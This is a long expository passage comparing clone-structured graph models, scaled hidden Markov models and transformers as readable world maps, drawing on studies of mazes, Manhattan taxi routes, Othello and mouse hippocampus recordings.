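A large vocabulary is one reason to drop the fixed emissions. Chiu and Rush (2020) point out in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* that clones then become impractical. Their model had 32,768 states for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which would allow only about three clones per word. They divided the states into 128 groups and let every state in a group produce any of that group's words. This kept training manageable, but the word no longer provides half of the state's label.

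Chiu and Rush scored their model by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 100 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, their model scored 116. A method that used the previous four words scored 141, and a strong LSTM scored 57.

The largest model in the recent work has 524,288 states. Its full transition table would have had 275 billion entries. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the table with two smaller sets of numbers, reducing the total to around 800 million. That is about as many as in GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Today's leading language models are hundreds of times larger.

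| Test | Ordinary hidden Markov model | Model of Zhang and colleagues | SEDD, a neural diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | At most 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 321 | 190 | At most 40 |

The model is fairly close to the neural network at predicting letters but much worse at predicting words and word pieces. Its perplexity of 190, compared with the network's 40, means about 2.2 extra bits per piece of text. Zhang and colleagues also found they could ignore up to 90% of the hidden states during prediction without much loss. In a model with 524,288 states, a reader would still have more than 52,000 to consider.

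Adding states is an inefficient way to remember more of a text, because each additional independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states needed, just as each switch did in the room. Earlier text affects the model's predictions only through its current state, which can carry at most $\log_2 H$ bits if the model has $H$ states. This limit is less than 15 bits for the 2019 models, which had 30,000 states, and 19 bits for the largest model, which has 524,288. Some of those bits are needed to record the latest word.

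Such a model can miss how an earlier word should change its predictions. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden Markov model to imitate GPT-2 Large and gave it the words "they fired the coach after just one", which should make "season" and "game" likely. When they changed "coach" to "employee", the model's predictions barely changed. The state it used to predict what came next carried almost no information about who had lost their job.

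*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness. A hidden Markov model predicts by averaging the predictions of its possible states, which makes it hard to give one word a high probability unless some state already does. Zhao and colleagues instead passed the logarithms of the state probabilities through an additional layer of learned weights. With this change, a small hidden Markov model matched a two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, though a gap remained on a larger dataset. The change also makes the model harder to read. In the original model, a person can work out the prediction from the states and their probabilities, but in the new one they also need the extra weights, which can have effects that are not apparent from any single state.

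Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that clone models could scale by using sparse tables and dividing the hidden state into several parts, but they leave this for future work. Dividing the state might avoid the doubling, as the separate graphs for the room and its switches did.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues use a neural language model to interpret the text so far and choose probabilities for the hidden states, then use a hidden Markov model to calculate what could follow. The system's perplexity was 60% lower than an ordinary hidden Markov model's on the next word, and 10–15% lower over longer continuations. Because the hidden Markov model can calculate the probability of future events exactly, the system can also steer a language model towards text that meets a given requirement. But its graph would show a reader only what follows from each state. The reason for being in that state, such as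 the difference between a coach and an employee, would be inside the neural network.

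## Can equally readable maps be drawn from neural networks?

The CSCG's graphs became hard to read when the world gained switches or the training data were English text, so the form of the model doesn't guarantee a readable map. Using a different model in the same room can test whether that form is necessary for one.

A neural network is a useful comparison because it has no transition table to draw. Its internal state after each observation is a list of hundreds of numbers, from which researchers have to extract any map. A clear map is weaker evidence of what the network learned if they needed the floor plan to find it.

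### Forcing a transformer to use codes

In 2024, Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including George, ran an experiment similar to the one with the four-colour room. Their room had 15 by 20 squares, about six times as many as the four-colour room, but only four observations, and the same patch of 4 by 4 squares appeared in it twice. The training data were 2,048 random walks of 400 steps each, about 16 times as many steps in total as in the four-colour room. As in a CSCG, the actions were bare numbers.

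The model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence by looking back over the earlier ones. An ordinary transformer can use everything it has computed about the walk to make its prediction. Dedieu and colleagues added a *discrete bottleneck*, which replaces the transformer's output after each observation with the nearest entry in a learned list of 1,000 codes. If $y_n$ is the output after observation $n$ and $d_k$ is code number $k$, the chosen code is

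$$c_n=\arg\min_{k}\lVert y_n-d_k\rVert^2.$$

A small network then predicts the next observation using only this code and the agent's next action, so the choice among 1,000 codes has to capture everything about the past that the prediction needs. The codes therefore serve a similar purpose to the hidden states of a CSCG, but unlike those states, each code can correspond to more than one observation.

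This first design predicted well but produced a bad map. To predict one step ahead, a code only has to determine what the agent will see after each of the four actions. Two squares can therefore share a code if their neighbours have the same colours. In a 15-by-20 room coloured at random with four colours, about 106 pairs of interior squares will match in this way. With 12 colours, only one or two pairs will match by chance, although the repeated patch still contains identical neighbourhoods.

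Giving different locations the same code doesn't harm the next prediction, but it makes route planning unreliable. A path on the map can enter the shared node from one part of the room and leave it into another, creating a shortcut that doesn't exist in the room. The procedure for grouping equivalent states would cause the same error if it stopped too early.

Dedieu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to predict the next three observations from the current code and the next three actions:

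$$\mathcal L_n=-\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\log P(x_{n+j}\mid c_n,a_n,\ldots,a_{n+j-1}).$$

The code now has to distinguish squares whose surroundings differ anywhere within three steps. That is enough to tell apart matching squares in different copies of the repeated patch, because even the patch's inner squares are only two steps from the outside.

The other remedy was to have the network predict the next code as well as the next observation. If two squares lead to different codes, the squares themselves need different codes, so a distinction can spread backwards through the room one step at a time. The target codes came from a slowly changing copy of the network.

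### From codes to a map

To build the map, Dedieu and colleagues counted how often each action led from one code to another. They drew an arrow wherever the count passed a threshold, so a rarely used door could disappear, as it could with the cutoff for gradCSCG. They then removed nodes with too few neighbours and merged nodes connected to the same neighbours. For a version of the model that used four codes in parallel, they treated two sets of codes as the same place if at least three codes matched.

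None of these steps used the floor plan. An ordinary shortest-path program then searched the graph for routes between two points on a new walk. A route counted as a success if it was valid and shorter than the 300 steps the agent had taken between those points. The network without a bottleneck had no graph to search, so the researchers generated 100 random walks from it and looked for one that seemed to reach the target. They did the same with an LSTM, the recurrent network from the text experiments. The table gives averages over ten rooms.

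| Model | Next observation correct | Shorter valid route found | Length compared with the best route | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 30% | 16.8 times | No map |
| LSTM | 98.9% | 32% | 16.8 times | No map |
| One code, one step ahead | 98.9% | 7% | 1.0 times | 0.53 |
| One code, next code also predicted | 98.7% | 99% | 1.0 times | 0.12 |
| One code, three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times | 0.12 |
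| Four codes, three steps ahead | 99.0% | 97% | 1.0 times | 0.19 |

The models are almost the same in the first column but very different in the second, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether a map extracted from a network will be useful. The planning test is less informative about the ordinary transformer, because the researchers never tried to extract a map from it. Its poor routes show that random sampling is a bad way to plan, but it might still contain a good map.

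The last column measures how many changes would turn the learned graph into the true one, as a share of the changes needed to delete both graphs. Dedieu and colleagues are a little generous in calling their best maps nearly identical in structure to the real rooms. If the two graphs are the same size, a score of 0.12 means changes equal to about a quarter of the nodes and connections in one of them. The real figure may be lower, because the program stopped searching for a better match after 15 minutes.

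In rooms with 12 colours, the map with the lowest error was one of the worst for planning. The four-code model that predicted one step ahead had an error of 0.03 but found shorter valid routes in only 59% of cases. The version that predicted three steps ahead had an error of 0.16 but found them in nearly all cases. In the example Dedieu and colleagues illustrate, the one-step map would probably look excellent to a person, but it has four merged nodes, which are enough to send routes across the room through shortcuts that don't exist.

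The published drawing of the 300-square room places each node at the true position where its code was most often active. Its neat shape therefore comes from the floor plan, and the planning results are much better evidence than the drawing that the connections are right. For a map of a cube, the researchers instead used a force-directed layout, which positions nodes based on their connections.

### Does the network need clones?

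The same method worked on several of the worlds that CSCGs had already mapped. On the surface of a cube with 12 observations, the three-step model found shorter valid routes in 99% of cases, averaging 3% longer than the best routes. Dedieu and colleagues also tested simulated three-dimensional rooms, where the agent could move forward or turn. A simple clustering program sorted the images it saw into 128 groups. Models with one code failed to train properly there, but the four-code, three-step model found shorter routes in 99.95% of cases. Its maps had four nodes for each location, one per heading, like the first-person maps from CSCGs.

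On GINC, the artificial text from five generators, the transformer's graph formed five clusters, as the CSCG's did. The transformer was slightly less accurate than the larger CSCG on long sequences, but it made better use of examples. With three-word sequences, the four-code version's accuracy rose from 43% without examples to 68% with 64 of them, while the CSCG's never exceeded 53%.

Dedieu and colleagues also built a version closer to a CSCG, which reserved a separate set of codes for each observation. This gave no major benefit overall, though it solved the three-dimensional rooms with a single code. It would also have been at a disadvantage in a new room with new colours, because none of its old codes could be used for them. After training on up to 10,000 small rooms that shared a pattern but had different colours, the standard version could map an unfamiliar room of that kind from four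 random walks without changing its weights. A CSCG needs a separate rebinding procedure to do something similar.

These results are good evidence that clones aren't necessary for a clear map of a room. But the transformer had an unusual bottleneck that forced it to represent each situation as one of a limited number of codes. The CSCG shares this constraint, so the clear maps can't be attributed to the room alone.

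The experiment also doesn't show which method gives the clearer map, because Dedieu and colleagues didn't train a CSCG in their 15-by-20 room, and nobody asked people to read both maps and predict what each model would do. Later networks have extended the approach with abilities that don't require a map a person can read. *MapFormer* (2025) removes the built-in distinction between observations and actions, so the network has to learn which symbols represent movement and that opposite movements cancel. *Vector Quantization in the Brain* (2025) describes a model that infers the actions behind one series of images and applies them to a different starting image.

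### Which model copes better with size?

One reason for using a transformer was the size of the CSCG's transition table. For 128 observations with 50 clones each, a full table has about 41 million entries for each action. Dedieu and colleagues compare this with the memory used by one attention layer, the part of a transformer that looks back over the sequence. That memory grows as $N^2+ND$ for a sequence of $N$ items, each represented by $D$ numbers, and comes to about 260,000 in their experiments. Their map also stores only the transitions that occur.

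This comparison is somewhat unfair to the CSCG. It leaves out the transformer's weights and its other layers, and it assumes that the CSCG stores every block of its table, including the empty ones.

The CSCG often needs less computing time than the attention layer. With $M$ clones per observation, its time to process a sequence grows as $M^2N$, compared with $N^2D$ for the attention layer. With $N=400$ and $D=256$, the CSCG takes longer only if it has over 320 clones per observation, which would be enough for 1,280 squares in a four-colour room. Memory is therefore the more serious limit, especially with a large vocabulary.

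The transformer's method of extracting a map doesn't solve the problem of drawing one. If each combination of ten switches needs its own code, the extracted graph will have as many nodes as a correct CSCG and just as many crossing lines.

### Two maps of Manhattan from one network

Researchers have also looked for maps in transformers without a bottleneck. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

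The best network, trained on random walks between the two points, almost always proposed a legal turn, but that is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore tested whether the network treated two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, in the same way. A network that tracks its location should accept the same continuations after either route. The random-walk network passed this test in only half of the cases. It was also fragile, completing 74% of its routes without an illegal move when the researchers forced it to take a random legal turn 75% of the time. Networks trained on the shortest routes did far worse, and forcing 1% of turns reduced the success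 rate of one from 99% to 69%.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by 6,400 of the network's routes. Their program kept the real intersections in place and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map from those routes looked much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

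Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the same network's internal activity and reached a very different conclusion. They computed a characteristic pattern for each intersection by averaging the activity over many visits and subtracting the network's overall average. On new routes, these patterns identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

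The network also used these patterns. In 200 test cases, the researchers removed the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another intersection near the destination. The network then chose the turn that would have been right from that second intersection 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with patterns for random intersections. Because the edits changed what the network did, they are much stronger evidence for an internal map than decoding alone.

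Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the network losing track of where it was. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long rides far from the destination, the pattern for the true location weakens. A pattern for another intersection can then take over and cause an illegal turn. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network also had the right location at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they examined from the continuation test, including the 94 pairs that failed.

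This convincingly explains why the map drawn from the routes was so messy. That map is still useful because it shows mistakes the taxi really makes. Someone who planned with the network's internal map would not foresee the illegal turns that occurred on 8.5% of the rides in the same test.

The internal map is also harder to read than a good CSCG. To see where a street leads, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's pattern, supplied a turn and recorded which other pattern grew most. This method identified the correct intersection for 77% of streets. If errors were independent, someone who followed the resulting map for ten streets would end up in the right place 7% of the time. Another method, which trained a separate decoder for each direction, was right 89% of the time, which under the same assumption gives 32% over ten streets.

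Researchers must know the true intersection at each moment to find the patterns with either method. This makes the methods good ways to check for a map that researchers already have. Someone with the network but no map of Manhattan would need another method, such as using the codes in the bottleneck.

Knowing the streets is also not enough to predict a taxi's route. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate pattern that represented the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns more than 99% of the time, but on the longest trips it reached the destination only 23% of the time, down from 94%. A CSCG's graph has a similar limitation because it doesn't contain the goal.

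### What the training walk contributes

The Manhattan experiments show that networks of the same size can learn good or bad maps of the same city, depending on their training data. Beckmann and colleagues trained some networks on random walks and others on slightly varied shortest routes. After training on random walks, 99.6% of intersections passed the decoding test, compared with 17.1% after training on the shortest routes. The random-walk dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

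Nearly all the clear CSCG maps also came from random exploration. Any kind of model might produce a poor map of the same room if it were trained on an animal's or a person's habitual routes instead. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the world, researchers would also have to keep the walks the same.

The training objective also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Their method is close to Dedieu and colleagues' remedy of predicting the next code, but it does not force the state to be a code. They trained for six passes over the Manhattan random walks, compared with one in the original study.

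| Measure | Ordinary training | Also predicting the next internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between unfamiliar pairs of points | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Same continuations after two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the internal state | 160 | 53 |

When Teoh and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the new network's routes, the false streets were sparse and mostly local. Beckmann and colleagues later compared the two training methods in smaller networks. Their street decoder was right in 95% of tests when the network was trained on the next internal state, and in 82% when it was trained the ordinary way. The clarity of the map therefore depends partly on how a neural network is trained, and other training can produce clearer maps than ordinary prediction does.

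### Reading a board inside a network

Othello is a board game in which a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games. The training data contained only the sequence of squares where players had put discs, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

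Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activities, was wrong for at least 20% of squares, while a more flexible probe was wrong for only 1.7%. The researchers also changed the internal activity so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board.

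However, a flexible probe can do some of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe computed the board from the moves, while the network never did. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this concern. It found that a linear probe works well if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, the labels earlier researchers had used.

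The network's state at any moment fits on a single drawing of an 8-by-8 board, because it describes each square separately. A CSCG would need at least one state for every board it had to distinguish, and its graph would be too large to draw. With three possible contents for each of the 64 squares, there are up to about $10^{30}$ arrangements, though many can never occur in a game. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the probe for the whole board can be built from one set of numbers for the squares, another for the colours and a matrix that combines them. The same kind of division into parts would make the room with ten switches easy to draw.

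A drawing of the board has no arrows, though, so to predict the network's next move, a person has to apply the rules of Othello and assume that the network does the same. Cao, Hindupur and Ba tested this assumption in *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026). They measured the total probability that the network gave to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking whether its most likely move is legal. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. Someone who relied on the rules would be right most of the time, but would underestimate the chance of an illegal move near the end.

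Cao and colleagues also tried to recognise illegal moves from the network's activity. Linear probes trained on labelled examples could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could classify illegal moves as using an occupied square, failing to trap any discs or being played out of turn. Another method, which needed no labels, measured how much the activity changed from one move to the next, and compared the moves before and after a suspected violation. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying it to features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the activity into simpler parts, raised this to about 75%.

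That is a useful warning signal but far weaker than an arrow in a graph. Cao and colleagues also haven't shown that the changes they measured cause illegal moves. For now, people can read the network's board much more reliably than its rules for moving from one board to the next.

Training on real games again produced less structure than training on random ones. Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks treat two openings alike when both lead to the same board. The network trained on championship games failed on most such pairs, while the one trained on random games did well.

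### A map the model uses and a map taken from it

Nikzad and colleagues distinguish a map that a model computes with from one extracted afterwards, but this distinction only partly holds for the transformer with a bottleneck. Its predictions have to pass through the codes, so the nodes of the map are part of the computation. The arrows are not part of it, because the transformer works out each new code from the whole recent history and does not have to follow an arrow from the previous code.

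The network's predictions can therefore be correct even when the agent's position on the map is wrong. Dedieu and colleagues found that the agent's estimated position sometimes jumped between nodes with no arrow between them. This happened on about 5% of steps around the twentieth observation and on about 0.75% after the hundredth. In one stretch of ten observations, the position jumped five times while every prediction was correct. The researchers attribute the jumps to their clean-up procedure. Early in a walk, many codes represent the network's uncertainty about where the agent is. The procedure removes this uncertainty from the map by discarding these rare codes or assigning them to the nearest place, which is sometimes the wrong one.

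A CSCG represents the same uncertainty by spreading probability over several states of its graph, so a person can see it by shading each state according to its probability. A person can also edit the graph, and deleting the arrow through a door can change both the CSCG's predictions and its plans. Deleting that arrow from the transformer's extracted map makes the route program avoid the door, but the network will still predict what lies behind it.

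For planning, however, the extracted map can be just as informative. The route program searches only that map, so a person who applies the same program to the drawing will get the same route, and needs the network only to find out where the agent is. The map is a less certain guide to the network it came from. Researchers could test how well the two match by predicting new walks from the map alone and counting how often those predictions differ from the network's.

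A CSCG's picture also leaves things out, such as faint arrows and, in gradCSCG, the network that turns images into observations. That network processes one image at a time, so it can confuse two objects but can't carry information about where the agent has been. The undrawn part of the transformer, however, also contains the agent's memory of its walk.

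## Does the hippocampus hold such a graph?

If George and colleagues are right that the hippocampus works like a CSCG, then as an animal gains experience, its hippocampus should start to use different neurons for places that look the same but are followed by different events. To test this, researchers have to track the same neurons while the animal learns.

### Two corridors that differ in one pattern

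Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, did this with 11 mice. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head fixed while screens showed a virtual corridor 230 centimetres long. The corridor had two versions, shown in an unpredictable order. Both had mostly grey walls and two reward zones, each with its own wall pattern. The mouse could get water in the near zone in one version and in the far zone in the other. The only visible difference between the versions was a pattern near the start, called the indicator, which the mouse had to remember until it reached the right zone.

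The mice trained for an average of about nine daily sessions. At first they licked for water everywhere, then mainly in the two zones. Next they learned to stop licking after receiving water, and finally to lick only in the correct zone. During training, Sun and colleagues used a microscope to record neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. They tracked the same cells from day to day, almost 4,000 per mouse on average.

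To compare two positions, the researchers calculated the correlation between every neuron's average activity at one and at the other. In most mice, the four grey stretches of a corridor had moderately similar activity in the first session, but much less similar activity by the third. Activity in the two versions of the corridor took longer to diverge. It generally diverged first just before the far reward zone, then just before the near one, although the walls at these positions looked identical in both versions. This is the average order, and some mice seem to have learned differently.

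Activity at the start and end of the corridor stayed similar in most mice. A good clone model would do the same, because once the mouse has had its water, it has no information about which version comes next.

Sun and colleagues call the result an *orthogonalized state machine*. A state machine is a system with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. "Orthogonalized" means that the activity patterns for different states have become almost unrelated. One state might be "the grey stretch before the near zone, in the version with water there". The state therefore includes the mouse's memory of the indicator, as a clone would.

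The mice could also reuse what they had learned. Three of them later trained with new pairs of indicator patterns and needed an average of 147 trials per pair, compared with 483 for the original pair. Neural activity changed at the indicator but stayed much the same elsewhere.

In another test, the researchers occasionally lengthened the grey stretches. When the indicator signalled water in the near zone, cells for the stretch before that zone stayed active until the mouse arrived. When it signalled water in the far zone, activity soon switched to the pattern for the stretch before the far zone, as if the mouse had already passed the near one. The activity switched back when the near zone came into view. This resembles a CSCG in a stretched room, where a clone becomes active wherever the recent sequence fits. However, Sun and colleagues left the comparison with models on these altered corridors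 for future work.

### Which models learned as the mice did?

For the original task, they compared the mice with several models. They turned each trial into a sequence of 26 symbols, one for every 10 centimetres of corridor and three for the dark interval between trials. Their CSCG had 100 clones for each of the eight distinct symbols. It received no actions, so it was strictly a cloned hidden Markov model.

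The task needs only about 40 of the 800 available states. The shared parts need 12, and the part from the indicator to the far reward zone needs 14 for each version. The learned graph has two branches for the middle of the corridor and a single path for the parts the versions share.

| Model | Separated positions that look alike? | Same order as the average mouse? |
|---|---|---|
| CSCG | Yes | Yes, with the main encoding |
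| Recurrent network with softmax | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with a local learning rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with standard units | No | Not applicable |
| LSTM | Only with a penalty for similar activity | Not reported |
| Transformer | No | Not applicable |

The networks that failed to separate the positions still predicted the next symbol accurately, because accurate prediction doesn't require unrelated activity patterns. Suppose a network with two units has the activity (10, 1) in one version of the corridor and (10, 3) in the other. These patterns point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the second number is enough to tell the versions apart. A transformer has even less need to separate the grey stretches, because it can attend to the earlier indicator when it reaches a reward zone.

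The models that matched without a penalty all make their units compete. Softmax, for example, scales the units' activity to add up to one, so the strongest can suppress the rest. The probabilities of the clones in a CSCG also add up to one. When the model is certain about its state, one clone has all the probability, so any two states it can tell apart automatically have unrelated activity. The final match is therefore good evidence that hippocampal neurons compete, but weaker evidence for a clone graph in particular. The spiking network reached a similar result without an explicit transition table, by strengthening connections according to when its neurons fired.

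The order of learning distinguishes the models better. Only the CSCG consistently separated the grey stretches within a corridor first, then the positions before the far zone, and then those before the near zone. In the other models that separated the versions, the positions before the near zone often diverged first, or at the same time as those before the far zone.

However, the order in which the CSCG separates positions depends on how the researchers encoded the reward. A mouse can see the zone and taste the water at once, but the model takes one symbol at a time. In the main encoding, the wall pattern came before the water, because a mouse can see the zone before it gets there. When Sun and colleagues put the water first, the CSCG often began by separating the positions before the near zone, unlike the average mouse.

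The lengths of the gaps between informative symbols suggest why. With the water first, the model has to retain the indicator across three uninformative symbols before the input shows whether the near zone has water, and then retain that outcome across four more before the far zone. In the main encoding, both gaps are four symbols long. All the encodings gave the same final graph, so that result is more robust than the order. The order favours the CSCG only if the main encoding resembles the input to the mouse's hippocampus, and a fair comparison would try the same encodings on every model.

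### Cells that depend on the past

Older recordings had already found *splitter cells*, hippocampal neurons that fire differently at the same place depending on where the animal has been or is going. On the stem of a T-shaped maze, for example, a splitter cell may fire before a left turn but not before a right turn. Nalluru and colleagues consider these cells a hallmark of hidden states, and the cells correspond well to the two chains of clones that a CSCG learns for the stem. In the 2025 mouse study, many neurons became splitter cells during training, though they formed a continuum with ordinary place cells. A label such as "place cell" could therefore become wrong from one week to the next.

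Other neurons fire most strongly on one lap of a track and weakly at the same position on other laps. Raju and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated laps, where smoothing from the pseudocount leaves some probability on the clones for the other laps.

Raju and colleagues compared a CSCG with eleven kinds of published findings, including the effects of moving walls, landmarks and barriers. It is impressive that one model reproduces so many of them. But the comparisons mostly concern the kind of change, such as a field splitting in two, and many models could reproduce any one of these changes. The mouse study is a harder test because it follows the course of learning.

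### Two rooms facing opposite ways

One of the eleven comparisons initially failed. When a rat explores two identical rooms that face the same direction, some of its place cells fire at the same spot in both. This repetition disappears if the rooms face opposite directions. The CSCG's place fields repeated in both arrangements, unless Raju and colleagues gave the model a heading signal or retrained it with an asymmetrical connection between the rooms.

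A rat gets its own heading signal from *head direction cells*, each of which fires when the rat's head points in a particular direction. *Lesions of the Head Direction Cell System Increase Hippocampal Place Field Repetition* (Harland, Grieves and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the hippocampus uses this signal to tell the rooms apart. The researchers damaged a brain region that the signal depends on in one group of six rats, and performed sham surgery on another six. The rats explored four identical compartments, arranged either in parallel or like the spokes of a wheel.

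In the parallel compartments, nearly two-thirds of place cells in both groups had similar firing maps across compartments, with an average correlation of at least 0.5. In the spoke arrangement, this share fell to about 18% in the rats with sham surgery but only to 44% in those with damage. Removing the heading signal thus made rats more like the CSCG, which had itself become more like a rat when given that signal. This is good evidence that the model differed from rats because it lacked an input, not because of its learning method.

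The repetition also seems to affect behaviour. *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers over head direction and place cell spatial firing* (2021) reports that animals struggled to tell the parallel compartments apart but had little difficulty with the spokes. Damage to the heading system made the spokes harder to distinguish too.

Recordings from a maze of similar alleys show a less clear-cut mismatch. *Leveraging place field repetition to understand positional versus nonpositional inputs to hippocampal field CA1* (2025) describes cells that fired in several places of the same type, with 3.6 such fields on average. No cell fired in every alley. A clone representing all the alleys would be active in every one, so the real cells must have had some information about the animal's position in the whole maze. A partly trained CSCG might also merge some alleys while keeping others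 separate, so this finding doesn't rule the model out.

### The main rivals

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, proposed a neural network that learns the structure of a problem separately from the objects in it. When a new problem has the same structure, the network can infer relationships it hasn't observed. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026) gives spatial layouts and social hierarchies as examples of such structures. It also notes that the network's activity resembles that of several cell types in the hippocampus and in the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that sends the hippocampus much of its input.

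This is a better account of how animals apply general rules in new places, since a CSCG has to learn separately, for every state, that a step west undoes a step east. It also covers the entorhinal cortex, whereas the CSCG doesn't explain why grid cells there fire at regularly spaced locations. But Sun and colleagues point out that it doesn't address how an animal could quickly learn new hidden states in a new environment. And it has no graph that a person could edit when a path closes, according to Raju and colleagues, who developed the CSCG.

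The *successor representation* describes each state by the states that are likely to follow it. If $P$ is the table of transitions under the animal's usual behaviour, the representation is

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[z_t=s']\;\Big|\;z_0=s\Bigr],\qquad M=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

Each entry is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ from $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each entry by the reward in $s'$ and adding the results gives the expected future reward from $s$. If the reward moves, the animal can recalculate this total without relearning the transitions. The theory can also explain why some place fields stretch backwards along an animal's path. If a rat always runs to the right and $\gamma=0.9$, a cell for one position has an activity of 0.73 three steps before that position and none after it.

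The successor representation handles ambiguous places less well because, as Sun and colleagues note, it needs a list of states to start with. If the list has only one state for a grey stretch, it can't split that state in two. Earlier versions also assumed that place fields were evenly spread, although real ones cluster around rewards and objects. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Yamazaki, 2026) reproduced this clustering by combining spatial signals with signals about context and motivation. Its model still receives the spatial signals as input, so it doesn't explain how an animal works out its location from ambiguous sensations. The two theories are compatible, since a program could calculate $M$ from a CSCG's transition table. The brain could likewise use one method to learn hidden states and another to predict rewards from them.

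### From hippocampal activity to a readable brain

Even a perfect match between the model and the recordings would identify only the nodes of the graph. The mouse study recorded when neurons were active but did not measure the connections between them. Its state diagrams therefore show the order in which activity patterns occurred, whereas the arrows in a CSCG come from the transition table the model uses to predict. Sun and colleagues also suggest that CA1 may inherit its separated patterns from CA3, a neighbouring region whose neurons connect extensively to each other. If the hippocampus has a transition table, it is more likely to be in CA3 than in CA1.

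When researchers locked some of the doors in a maze of four connected rooms, rats changed their routes, but their place fields stayed the same. The researchers concluded that place cells don't encode a map of connections. Raju and colleagues argue that the links between cells could hold this map, as the transition table does in their simulation with locked doors.

Separated patterns would still make a brain-like system easier to read, because an observer can more easily identify the active state when each state has a nearly unrelated pattern. In the transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes, the patterns for different intersections overlapped, and the network sometimes confused them. Even with separated patterns, the observer has to name the states. Sun and colleagues did this using the mouse's position and the version of the corridor, both of which they controlled.

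The evidence also doesn't show how the rest of the brain stores knowledge. Nalluru and colleagues cite evidence of hidden states in the prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, but a region can represent such states without storing them as a graph. *The Transmitter's Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus (2026)* describes a preprint in which some mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still learned their way through a complex maze. Another team's preprint reports spatial information throughout the brains of typical mice.

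Despite these results, the hippocampus may be important in a typical mouse. A brain that develops without one may use different circuits, and The Transmitter notes that it is unclear whether typical mice learn the maze in the same way. Nalluru and colleagues cite experiments in which mice needed the hippocampus to infer a hidden context. But the preprints show that success in a maze is poor evidence for a hippocampal graph, and that a complete record of the hippocampus could leave out spatial information the animal uses.

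Even if the cortex used clones, no one could draw a single graph of everything a mouse knows. The mouse's task has about 40 states because the animal has to remember only one fact, which indicator it saw. Each further independent fact would double the number of branches, just as each switch doubled the states of the room.

A brain-inspired AI system might use such a graph for only part of its knowledge. George told Cashin-Garbutt in 2022 that his team was working to combine cognitive maps with perception, dynamics and concept learning in one architecture. A person might be able to read the map in such a system, but would need other methods to learn how the system recognises objects or forms the concepts it uses to choose a goal.
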